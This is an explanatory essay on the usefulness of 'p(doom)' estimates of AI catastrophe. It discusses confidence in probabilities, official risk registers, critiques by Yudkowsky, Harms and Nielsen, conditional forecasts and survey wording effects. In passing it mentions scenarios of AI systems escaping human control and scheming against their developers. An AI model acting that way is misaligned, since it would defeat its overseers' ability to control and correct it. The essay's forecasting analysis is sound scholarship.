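Alexander gave a fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction the same 50% chance of heads, although he knew much more about the first. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) say such estimates differ in confidence, meaning how sound a basis an analyst has for a probability. Confidence in this sense depends on how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much further study is likely to change the estimate.

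In standard decision theory, the reliability of the evidence does not directly affect which choice is best. A 50% chance justifies the same bet whether it is based on a thousand observations or on ignorance, and most decision theorists consider it a mistake to treat the two differently. Friedman and Zeckhauser think reliability still matters, for a reason close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Many people believe that a government should not harm anyone without concrete evidence, however probable it thinks the benefits are. Courts similarly exclude hearsay because jurors can become certain of a defendant's guilt on poor evidence.

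President George W. Bush applied this standard in 2007, when his intelligence chief Michael Hayden briefed him on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but his analysts could not find the other facilities such a programme would need, so he reported the conclusion with low confidence. Bush decided that the low confidence made a pre-emptive attack too hard to justify.

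Four years later, President Obama ordered the raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected hideout in Pakistan despite poor evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that analysts had been more certain about al-Kibar, with better evidence and less disagreement. The presidents differed in what they could gain by waiting. The Syrian reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, and American intelligence could keep watching it. In Pakistan, the analysts had run out of practical ways to learn more, and bin Laden might have moved if Obama had waited.

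Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and conclude that estimates of extinction by AI do badly on the quality of evidence and the range of opinion. They do not draw a conclusion about the value of further study, but they believe that almost no available evidence can change anyone's forecast of such an extinction. If they are right, governments would gain little by waiting for better forecasts. That is awkward for their argument because it weakens the case for putting off the decision, though it is not in itself a reason to restrict AI.

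Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials can use information about confidence. They asked 223 security professionals at the National War College, an American institution for mid-career officers and officials, to judge three proposed operations. For one of these, a raid to rescue hostages, some participants read that there was a 60% chance the hostages were in the building, and others read 75%. The researchers separately varied the amount of reliable evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the prospect of learning more. All three affected how participants judged the proposals. This suggests that officials can make sense of a probability when it comes with a sentence or two about the evidence. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and 60% is much easier to think about than 1 in 1,000.

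Governments can accept this work and still use numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into a single, clearer figure. The head of the team searching for bin Laden put the chance that he was in a suspected hideout at 95%, while Michael Morell, the deputy director of the CIA, said 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team had had recent successes, whereas he remembered how wrong the agency had been about Iraq's weapons. The numbers were useful to Obama because he could question the people who gave them, which a legislator who reads a p(doom) in a newspaper cannot do.

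### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

Even a well-founded number may not help with the decision at hand. Harford retells a story from a 1996 book by the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. The planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about which machines would supply it. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still left the company unprepared for customers who wanted laptops and game consoles. Harford thinks the planners should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

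Similarly, a regulator who knew that AI had exactly a 10% chance of causing extinction would not know whether to guard against terrorists who use it to design a virus or against systems that escape human control. These dangers call for different laws. Harford questions whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulation. But his example is a stronger objection to a single total than to numbers in general. The computer company could have used a forecast of laptop sales, and a forecaster can divide the risk from AI by cause, much as Ord divided existential risk as a whole.

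### How official documents treat the risk

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the nearest thing to an official scientific consensus on AI, gives no probability for the worst outcomes. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts consider it plausible that this would end in human extinction, while others consider such catastrophes implausible. The report calls loss of control a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" and does not estimate that likelihood, even though Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, has a much-quoted personal estimate of 20% for catastrophe.

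Bengio and colleagues do use numbers for other questions. For example, they report a median forecast that AI will consume 7.4% of America's electricity by the end of 2030. For the pace of AI progress, they present four scenarios, ranging from a standstill to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, and call all four plausible without giving odds. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar division, and both contributed to the report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. But Bengio and colleagues cite gaps in the evidence rather than legitimacy. These gaps include a shortage of detailed studies of how AI systems might escape control and of estimates of how uncertain the relevant developments are.

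They call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also issued its warning in words rather than numbers. It concluded in July 2026 that there is no guarantee that increasingly capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026).

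*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their safety obligations under EU law. Developers who follow it must assess the probability and severity of every "systemic" risk (a risk of large-scale harm) they identify, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The company that profits from a model therefore also judges its dangers. But it must base its assessment on tests of the model and an analysis of how harm could come about, which gives regulators much more to examine than a probability alone.

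Britain publishes probabilities for many other dangers. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers the most serious risks to the country, from floods to attacks on satellites. After panels of outside experts have challenged the assessment, officials place each risk in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25% over the next five years, or two years for deliberate attacks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a likelihood of 5–25% for a catastrophic pandemic from an unknown pathogen.

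That figure contradicts a common argument against p(doom). The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that governments pay for pandemic preparations without a headline probability of the next pandemic, and recommends handling AI the same way, with cheap, reversible measures and limits that take effect when people observe particular harms. Britain does have such a probability, though it is a wide band, and past outbreaks offer a guide that AI lacks. The register is also mainly meant to help organisations prepare for emergencies, so its numbers do not have to justify the kind of restrictions that concern Narayanan and Kapoor.

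The register contains no probability of extinction by AI. It covers the worst plausible version of each danger and excludes "highly unlikely extremes". The UK government also classes AI as a chronic risk, one that does damage gradually over many years, and assesses such risks by a separate method. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the existing one already referred to AI as a chronic risk (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The category suits the slow effects of AI on jobs better than it suits a sudden loss of control.

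The register's scale can include the estimates that people quote. The table converts some of them to five-year probabilities, assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same every year.

| Estimate | Equivalent over five years | Band in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: AI kills all humans, above 10% in 10 years | above 5% | 5–25% or higher |
| Ord: existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, 1 in 10 in 100 years | 0.5% | 0.2–1% |
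| Ord: existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 in 100 years | 0.17% | below 0.2% |
| Ord: existential catastrophe from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 in 100 years | 0.005% | below 0.2% |

If British officials accepted Hubinger's estimate, they would have to rate extinction by AI at least as likely as the next catastrophic pandemic. Under their current method, they count AI in the risk register only where it makes other dangers worse, such as by helping criminals launch cyber attacks.

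## Objections to a single number from people who fear the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust p(doom) partly because people use it to argue for restrictions on AI. Some people who want the strictest restrictions also dislike it. Lists of p(doom) figures usually put Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%, but he wishes people would stop swapping such numbers. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he recalls spending two decades telling people at parties to stop swapping made-up dates for the arrival of human-level AI, and says that they began swapping p(doom) instead just as they seemed to be listening.

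Yudkowsky gives five objections to quoting a single number. The probability of doom depends on what people do about it, so a useful estimate would name the action. People who give the same number may have very different ideas of how events will unfold. The figures are rough, and turning an intuition into a number may distort it. Most people lack the basic calibration training needed to give a meaningful answer. And people have come to use the number as a badge of identity, like an astrological sign.

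Yudkowsky has long worried about forcing intuitions into numbers. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), he wrote that he does not always advise people to make up a probability, calculate with it and adopt the result as their belief or decision. He regards the laws of probability as binding, but thinks the calculations they require are often too hard for humans. The AI researcher Neel Nanda refused to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he was not confident in his answer and thought that the habit of asking people for quick estimates makes the figures seem more important than they are.

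### Asking about policies instead

Yudkowsky would rather people asked each other for "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction. One forum user, who believes that nobody could reliably control a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), answered that if human-level AI requires models many times larger than today's, the minimum is a permanent worldwide halt, which America and China would enforce by treaty. If someone could build it with a training run costing less than $50 million, the user thought that perhaps no policy would be enough. This person's hopes depend on the cost of training, which a reader couldn't have learned from a p(doom) alone.

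Other readers found the question hard to interpret. It is unclear whether the United Nations, American regulators or the AI companies would carry out the policy. Several measures might also work together even if none would suffice alone. And since every policy leaves some chance of extinction, the questioner still has to give a probability low enough to count as prevention. One reader proposed a risk no higher than that of nuclear war, which on Ord's estimates would mean reducing the risk from AI a hundredfold.

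Another reader imagined asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. Nobody could have guaranteed that a policy would work, and asking which policies best supported peace, and how, would have been more useful. With that change, Yudkowsky's question is a good way to learn how someone thinks. But it takes much longer to answer than a request for a probability, because most people who worry about AI have a rough idea of how likely disaster is, but few have a treaty in mind.

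### Forecasts by people who can change the outcome

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Doom Debates, the host Liron Shapira asked for his p(doom), and Harms replied that he hated the term. He thinks that humanity, at least as a species, controls its own fate, and that probability is the wrong tool for describing a situation in which we have power.

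People who state only a forecast may forget that they have a choice. Harms has illustrated this by asking people how likely they are to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next 60 seconds. A hidden observer might sensibly estimate the odds, but the person asked should just decide whether to say it. A reader objected that someone typing alone in a room, with no reason to speak, can truthfully put the probability near zero. Harms agreed, but pointed out that the probability is low because the person has chosen to stay silent.

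In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) writes that he became frustrated with the phrase "probability of doom" after routinely hearing staff at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no effect on the outcome. Nielsen takes the danger seriously, but he remembers that people largely dealt with earlier threats, such as the hole in the ozone layer. A forecast of ozone loss that ignored the possibility of a treaty would have left out the main reason things improved. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) makes a similar argument about technologies that could let a few people cause enormous destruction. The world's vulnerability to them depends on the ideas and institutions people develop, so forecasters cannot treat it as a fixed fact of nature.

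However, people often forecast events that they can influence. In a war they ask whether their side is likely to win, and early in a pandemic they ask whether hospitals will be overwhelmed. The answers depend on people's choices and help people make them. The captain of a school football team can expect to lose to professionals and still try everything to win. These examples show that people can forecast an outcome while trying to change it, but not that AI company staff manage to keep their forecasts separate from their efforts.

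Defenders of p(doom) also reply that one person's choices barely affect the probability of doom, so that person can forecast the future of AI almost as a spectator. One defender estimated that the probability would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between their best and worst possible behaviour. Harms answers that individuals belong to companies, movements and countries, whose decisions are made up of many people's decisions, and that by the same reasoning, no one would vote. The defenders are right about most people who discuss p(doom) casually, but wrong about several of the people whose figures newspapers print, such as Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies whose behaviour he is forecasting.

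### Making the number conditional

A forecaster can respond to this objection by giving a conditional probability, which is the probability of doom on the assumption that people follow a particular policy. A single p(doom) mixes these together. If the only choice were whether to pause AI development, then:

P(doom) = P(pause) × P(doom if pause) + P(no pause) × P(doom if no pause)

Harms was willing to tell Shapira that the chance of doom was between 80% and 95% if companies keep "charging forth". Shapira gave 50%, and explained that his figure already combined the futures with and without a pause. The two may agree about the danger. Suppose Shapira thought a pause was as likely as not, and put the chance of doom at 10% with a pause and 90% without one. His overall estimate would then be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%. Someone who thought a pause would make no difference could also reach 50%,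 but would have no reason to campaign for one.

One participant in an online discussion gave a 7% chance that any human would be alive in 100 years, rising to 98% if all AI research magically stopped. A critic of p(doom) replied that this was not misleading at all, because it included a deadline and showed the reasoning behind it. People who work on preventing AI takeover use more detailed conditions. One describes constantly estimating the risk if AI systems do or don't scheme against their developers, and if the leading company has a three-year lead over its rivals.

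A single number can also leave unclear which conditions it assumes. *Stop talking about p(doom)* distinguishes the chance that people die soon after someone builds human-level AI from the chance that they die soon after someone builds superintelligence. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends asking separately about the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques. A reader objected that developers will be using different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the answer could greatly overstate the danger. The reader also expected people to quote the answer as a forecast.

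Comparing the chance of doom with and without a pause in AI development can also mislead. Governments are most likely to pause after something frightening happens, which is also when the technology is most likely to be dangerous. The chance of doom might therefore be higher in futures with a pause than in futures without one, even if pausing always reduced the danger. Similarly, people who go to hospital are more likely to die that month than people who stay at home, but this doesn't mean that going to hospital raises their risk. To decide whether to pause, a government needs an estimate of what would happen if it imposed a pause in its present circumstances.

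### Pessimism that brings itself about

Harms imagines telling his wife that he sees an 8% chance that they will divorce in the next five years. She might take this to mean that he does not believe in the marriage and answer with 14%. He would then raise his own estimate, and they might eventually divorce because of the forecasts. He thinks they would do better to ask each other, "Do you also want to be married?"

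He sees the same danger when leaders of companies or countries say they don't expect their rivals to slow down. The rivals can infer that the speaker doesn't intend to slow down either. Suppose each of two AI companies would pause only if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to do so. Both will pause if they each put the chance at 90%, and neither will if they each put it at 10%. Either belief would be borne out, so the companies can't choose between them on accuracy.

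A low estimate can also become wrong if it makes people complacent. Harms has met people who give a low p(doom) because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down. Listeners may take the low figure as a reason to relax, although it assumes that people won't. Ord's total of 1 in 6 already allows for such a response, so it can be misread in the same way.

Stating the conditions largely solves this second problem. Someone who says "5% if we slow down and 60% if we don't" is not telling anyone to relax. Stating them helps the two companies less, because each still has to guess whether the other will pause, and announcing a pessimistic guess can still make things worse. A promise to pause if the other does would help more than any forecast. But Harms does not show that quoting a p(doom) has ever changed a company's plans. Companies can also judge their rivals' intentions from what they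 build and spend, not just what they say.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People often average several estimates of a risk, hoping the errors will cancel out. Harms illustrates how this can go wrong with people guessing the number of beans in a jar. The first person writes down 1,000. The world's leading expert on bean counting is about to write 5,000, but notices the first guess, decides 5,000 is probably too high and writes 3,000.

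Suppose the jar holds 3,500 beans. The adjustment helped the expert, whose error fell from 1,500 beans to 500, but it made the average worse. The two guesses would have averaged 3,000, which is 500 too low, but now they average 2,000, which is 1,500 too low. The first guess now counts once directly and again through its effect on the expert, so it has three quarters of the weight in the average instead of half.

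Estimates of existential risk are vulnerable to this problem, since Aird found that many of the people in his database had seen one another's figures. Harms therefore distinguishes his "inside view", which comes from his own understanding of AI, from his "outside view", which also allows for his ignorance and other people's opinions. He has tried and failed to tell a concrete story in which the development of superintelligence goes well, so his inside view of the risk is 100%. He doesn't think anyone is entitled to literal certainty, and the 80–95% he gave Shapira was his outside view. He wants people to use his inside view if they are averaging estimates and his outside view if they are predicting how he will behave.

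One reader pointed out that an outside view can contain original thinking. The reader's own outside view includes historical comparisons, such as what happened when modern humans met Neanderthals and whether the first standing armies staged coups against the governments that trained them. Harms conceded that he had oversimplified. Averaging inside views also has a drawback, because if pessimists answer 100% and optimists answer 0%, the average mainly reflects how many of each the pollster asked.

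*In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that people adjust their estimates to one another's, but adds that they would do this even if nobody stated a probability. That is probably true, as people also pick up opinions their friends express in words. Making the estimate conditional on a policy doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy a conditional probability just as easily. It would help more if forecasters said what they thought before hearing anyone else's number.

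### Trading evidence instead of conclusions

Harms thinks that people who discuss AI risk should usually tell each other what changed their minds, and by how much, instead of what they ended up believing. He invents a man called Gloomer, who is pessimistic by temperament and starts out with odds of 99 to 1 (99%) that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. Gloomer then learns of a promising method for controlling AI. It doesn't solve the whole problem, and he expects something else to go wrong, but his odds fall to 9 to 1 (90%).

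Anyone who asks for his p(doom) will hear 90% and may become more worried. But the only thing Gloomer has learned is good news. The rule for revising odds, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if humanity will go extinct with how probable it is if humanity will survive. Gloomer's odds of extinction fell by a factor of 11, so he must think the discovery is 11 times as likely if humanity survives. The table shows how people with different starting points should change their estimates if they accept that judgement and had not already heard of the discovery.

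| Probability of extinction before | Probability after |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% |

Someone who started at 50% and averaged that with Gloomer's 90% would move up to 70%, when Gloomer's evidence should have brought them down to 8%. Conversely, an optimist who has moved from 0.1% to 1% has found evidence of danger about as strong as Gloomer's evidence of safety, though their p(doom) still sounds reassuring.

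Yudkowsky's essay *Death with Dignity* described humanity's chances in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. When a forum user blamed the essay for p(doom), he replied that it was about fighting for changes in log-odds and was never an attempt to give an absolute number. Multiplying the odds adds to or subtracts from the log-odds, so a given piece of evidence shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount wherever they start. People can therefore discuss how much a discovery or a policy helps without first agreeing how likely doom is.

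A conditional p(doom) doesn't provide this information. Gloomer might say "90% if nobody pauses AI development", and his listeners still couldn't separate his temperament from his evidence. But the ratio of 11 is a personal judgement too. A listener who thinks Gloomer has misunderstood the method should use a different ratio, and one who has already heard about the method should not change their estimate again. Few people could say how much each thing they have read changed their estimate. They may also have little evidence to share. Nielsen thinks the current arguments for and against existential risk from superintelligence are not very good, because the problem is extremely hard, and he sees few people changing their minds about the main question. The likelihood ratios may therefore be close to 1 for most listeners.

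### A quick way to open a conversation

*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the number as a way to begin a discussion, because asking newcomers how likely AI is to kill everyone leads naturally to asking them why. Its author, whose own figure is about 80%, might put this question to someone who builds advanced models at an AI company. If the answer is below 1%, the two can discuss why anyone expects a disaster, and if it is 80%, they can go straight to what a person in that job should do. The author thinks p(doom) is not very useful between people who already know the arguments, and that the term itself is not particularly worth spreading.

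Shapira asks his guests on Doom Debates for a probability for a similar reason. If everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%, he would agree that arguing over 30% or 70% was a waste of time. But he says more than a third of his guests either give a figure outside that range or object to the question. He thinks the answer may provide only about one bit of information, as much as a yes or no to an evenly balanced question, though that bit can still be important. A debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball became much clearer to him once Tegmark had said above 90% and Ball below 0.1%, because their policies followed from those beliefs.

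Asking for a number can also reveal views that people would not volunteer. Some AI safety researchers are cheerful and describe the risk only as "high", as a climate scientist might describe the risk from climate change. When asked for a probability, they may reveal that they expect everyone to die. A commenter on *dont focus on updating p doom* agrees that the figure gets too much attention, but finds it an excellent way to learn quickly what someone understands and what they are missing. The commenter would also work on very different problems if their own p(doom) were below 20%.

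The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has defended the term p(doom) to Harms on the grounds that it is catchy and gets people to think about existential risk when they would otherwise ignore it. Nielsen accepts that p(doom) is good marketing, but thinks that concepts that spread well but explain badly eventually lead to collective mistakes. Harms agrees with Mowshowitz about the benefit but says there are alternatives to p(doom). He suggests asking people how worried they are that superintelligent AI could wipe out human civilisation. That question avoids false agreement over a number, but it invites answers like "fairly worried", which people can interpret in many ways, as Kent's colleagues did with verbal estimates of probability.

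Most of the objections to p(doom) don't rule out using it as an opening question. Nobody needs to average the answers or base a policy on them, and a follow-up question can bring out the evidence and conditions behind them. But this works only if people ask the follow-up, and even a very low answer can mislead. Harms has met people who accept that AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but put their p(doom) at roughly 0% because they expect it to keep a few thousand people alive.

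## Whether two people's estimates can be compared

Defenders of numerical estimates say that numbers let readers compare what different people believe. This works only if the people are estimating the same thing.

A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* invented a conversation in which two people use the term for different outcomes. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%. She means that people will probably lose control of their future to AI permanently, and she isn't particularly worried that it will kill everyone. Bob asks why AI would kill everyone. He says his own p(doom) is about 5% and that AI is worth the risk. But he is talking about extinction, and he thinks permanent disempowerment is 95% likely. Alice concludes that Bob considers disempowerment unlikely, although he thinks it is even more likely than she does. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether the benefits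 of AI would justify disempowerment.

### What people leave out

Isaac King, who wrote the essay, lists four things that p(doom) can mean: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds human-level AI, or shortly after someone builds superintelligence. He thinks there are about ten more. The probabilities depend on different questions, such as whether large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can reach human level, whether human-level AI would quickly turn into superintelligence, and how hard it would be to make a superintelligence pursue the aims people give it. Two people who agree on all of these questions may still quote different numbers because they define p(doom) differently.

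People often don't make clear which event they are estimating. When one of King's readers wrote that existential risk includes disempowerment, another objected that this isn't what "existential" means. The technical meaning does include disempowerment, but the ordinary word gives little guidance. A third reader would have counted the collapse of society as existential, but not a future in which humanity can never expand beyond the solar system. Ord's definition could exclude the collapse, if society recovered, and include staying in the solar system, if that wasted most of humanity's potential. People also disagree about what that potential is, so two people could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe. The third reader advised naming extinction or AI takeover directly.

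News reports can treat different events as if they were the same. Two days after Hubinger's post about AI killing all humans, Chivers (2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control might lead to extinction, but it is a different event, and people can give it a much higher probability, as the anonymous computer scientist in AI Impacts' interview did.

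Estimates of the risk of mass death depend on how many deaths the forecaster counts as mass death. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that there was more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes if business continued as usual, where "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Other forecasters set the threshold at 10% of the world's people, which is more than 800 million deaths.

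The deadline can make people seem to disagree more or less than they do. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills humanity, however far in the future. The concerned and sceptical groups whom Rosenberg and colleagues brought together gave estimates of 20% and 0.12% for this century, but 40% and 30% for the next 1,000 years. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, reports these figures in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), and thinks the groups disagree strongly about when AI will become dangerous. However, the 1,000-year question also included cases in which AI at least halved the human population and greatly reduced people's wellbeing, which may explain part of the agreement.

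Some estimates cover only disasters that a superintelligence causes. Participants at the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, for example, estimated only the chance that "superintelligent AI" would cause extinction by 2100. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* compared their estimates with those from a newer survey. The difference might be explained if the participants thought this chance was less than a quarter of the total existential risk from AI, but the commenter found this unlikely.

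Finally, a listener may not know whether a figure is the speaker's inside view or outside view. Harms gives 100% for one and 80–95% for the other, and a journalist could quote either.

### One panel, two scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about a global catastrophe caused by AI, which it defined as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. Participants estimated the probability of such a catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median answers, which the institute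 published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who says 2% and one who says 10% may therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and disagree only about how fast the technology is moving. If they knew this, they could stop arguing about the danger and look at the evidence on progress.

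To combine the two figures, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each scenario is. If the scenarios are equally likely, 2% and 10% average to 6%. The institute once reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but corrected this after commenters on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the survey had asked a different question. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would also have answered 23%. If professional forecasters can misdescribe a percentage from their own survey, casual users of p(doom) will surely make similar mistakes.

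The panel's answers also depended heavily on the size of the disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 1% or 5% for the global catastrophe. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures as the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI disaster by 2050.

The forecasters also differed about what it means for AI to be the cause. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, and attributed about two thirds of this risk to AI. In the slow-progress scenario, AI's share was about 30%. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated dangers such as nuclear war as mostly separate. If terrorists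 released an engineered virus after a chatbot had helped them with one step, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics, even if they agreed about every fact.

Some people don't restrict p(doom) to AI. A reader of King's essay gave made-up figures: a 5% chance that AI directly causes an avoidable doom, a 50% chance that humans cause doom with or without AI, and a 15% chance that AI prevents a doom that would otherwise have happened. The reader asked what single p(doom) these figures give. It would be 5% if AI must be the direct cause, and several times higher if any cause counts.

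### Whether one person's number is stable

Defining the question is the remedy for all these problems, but an exact question doesn't guarantee a stable answer. As part of the 2022 tournament, Karger and his colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through a website for survey participants. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%. Both fell between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts.

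The researchers then went back to people from the same sample with a list of about ten events of known probability. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Instead of a percentage, respondents filled in the X in "1 in X". Their answers fell by a factor of more than half a million:

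| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after seeing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. The estimate a government uses could determine whether it can justify almost any policy or almost none.

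The lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people picked the lowest number that remained. Karger could not tell whether these people were badly miscalibrated or just meant that the risk was very low. Someone who writes 2% may mean much the same thing, on a scale where 2% looks small.

The researchers changed the response format and added examples at the same time, so their result doesn't show which mattered more. One commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* thought the change of format alone would lower the answers, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another put more weight on the examples, and suggested showing some people the rare events as percentages and others more common events as "1 in X", such as a 1 in 100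 chance of dying in a car accident.

By September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts already had opinions about the risks and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still matter. If experts' answers fell by a factor of only 1,000, an estimate of 3% would become 0.003%.

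Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, doubts that the effect undermines her results. In the surveys' *FAQ*, she argues that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. The college graduates are a counterexample, because their median for extinction from all causes was also 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million. Her other two arguments are stronger. Many AI researchers gave much higher answers, which are hard to explain as attempts to write a tiny number. And those who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI had had more time to notice the mistake, but their figures were similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't.

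Karger accepts that the tournament's figures might all be too high or too low, but still thinks it is useful to compare them with one another. If a percentage scale inflates everyone's answers by about the same factor, a person who says 6% is still more worried than one who says 1%. This justifies comparing people only when they answered the same question in the same format. It doesn't justify comparing the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids, because astronomers calculate asteroid risk without surveying people, so their figure wouldn't be inflated in the same way.

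### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

The best evidence on how wording affects specialists' answers comes from two AI Impacts surveys, of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that respondents received one of several versions, chosen at random, of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

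| What causes the outcome | 2022 | 2023 | Share answering 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% (162) | 10% (661) | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% (655) | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so the loss-of-control version of the question should get the lower probability. In both years, however, its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Describing a specific way a disaster could happen may have made it seem more likely. The medians exaggerate the gap, though. Hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%, so a difference of four percentage points in the share answering 10% or more was enough to double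 the median.

Adding a deadline of 100 years made little difference either. The researchers may have thought nearly all the danger falls in this century, or given the same rough answer to any question about AI and extinction.

Every respondent also estimated the chance that the long-run effects of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines one day outperform people at every task. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but Grace says it isn't clear which outcomes people had in mind. Some mentioned risks other than extinction in their comments, and she sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. Journalists who report that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction are therefore claiming more than the survey supports.

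The 5% may also be less meaningful than its stability suggests. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else. Grace rightly cites this to show that the result does not depend on worried people being more eager to take part. But the matching medians would also make sense if many educated people simply write 5% when they consider something unlikely and can't rule it out.

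Response formats affected these specialists too. AI Impacts asked some of them for the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by particular years, and others for the year in which that chance would reach particular levels. The date with a 50% chance was 34 years away for those given years and 17 years away for those given probabilities. The wording of the milestone mattered even more. The specialists gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but of doing the same for every *occupation* only by 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. These shifts are tiny compared with a factor of half a million, but they matter because anyone who estimates the risk from AI by 2100 has to make an assumption about when such machines will arrive.

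After the 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025, Grace wrote in the FAQ that results from a 2024 survey were coming soon. These would show whether the medians held while AI was improving quickly, although people who expected a change would need to check that the wording had stayed the same.

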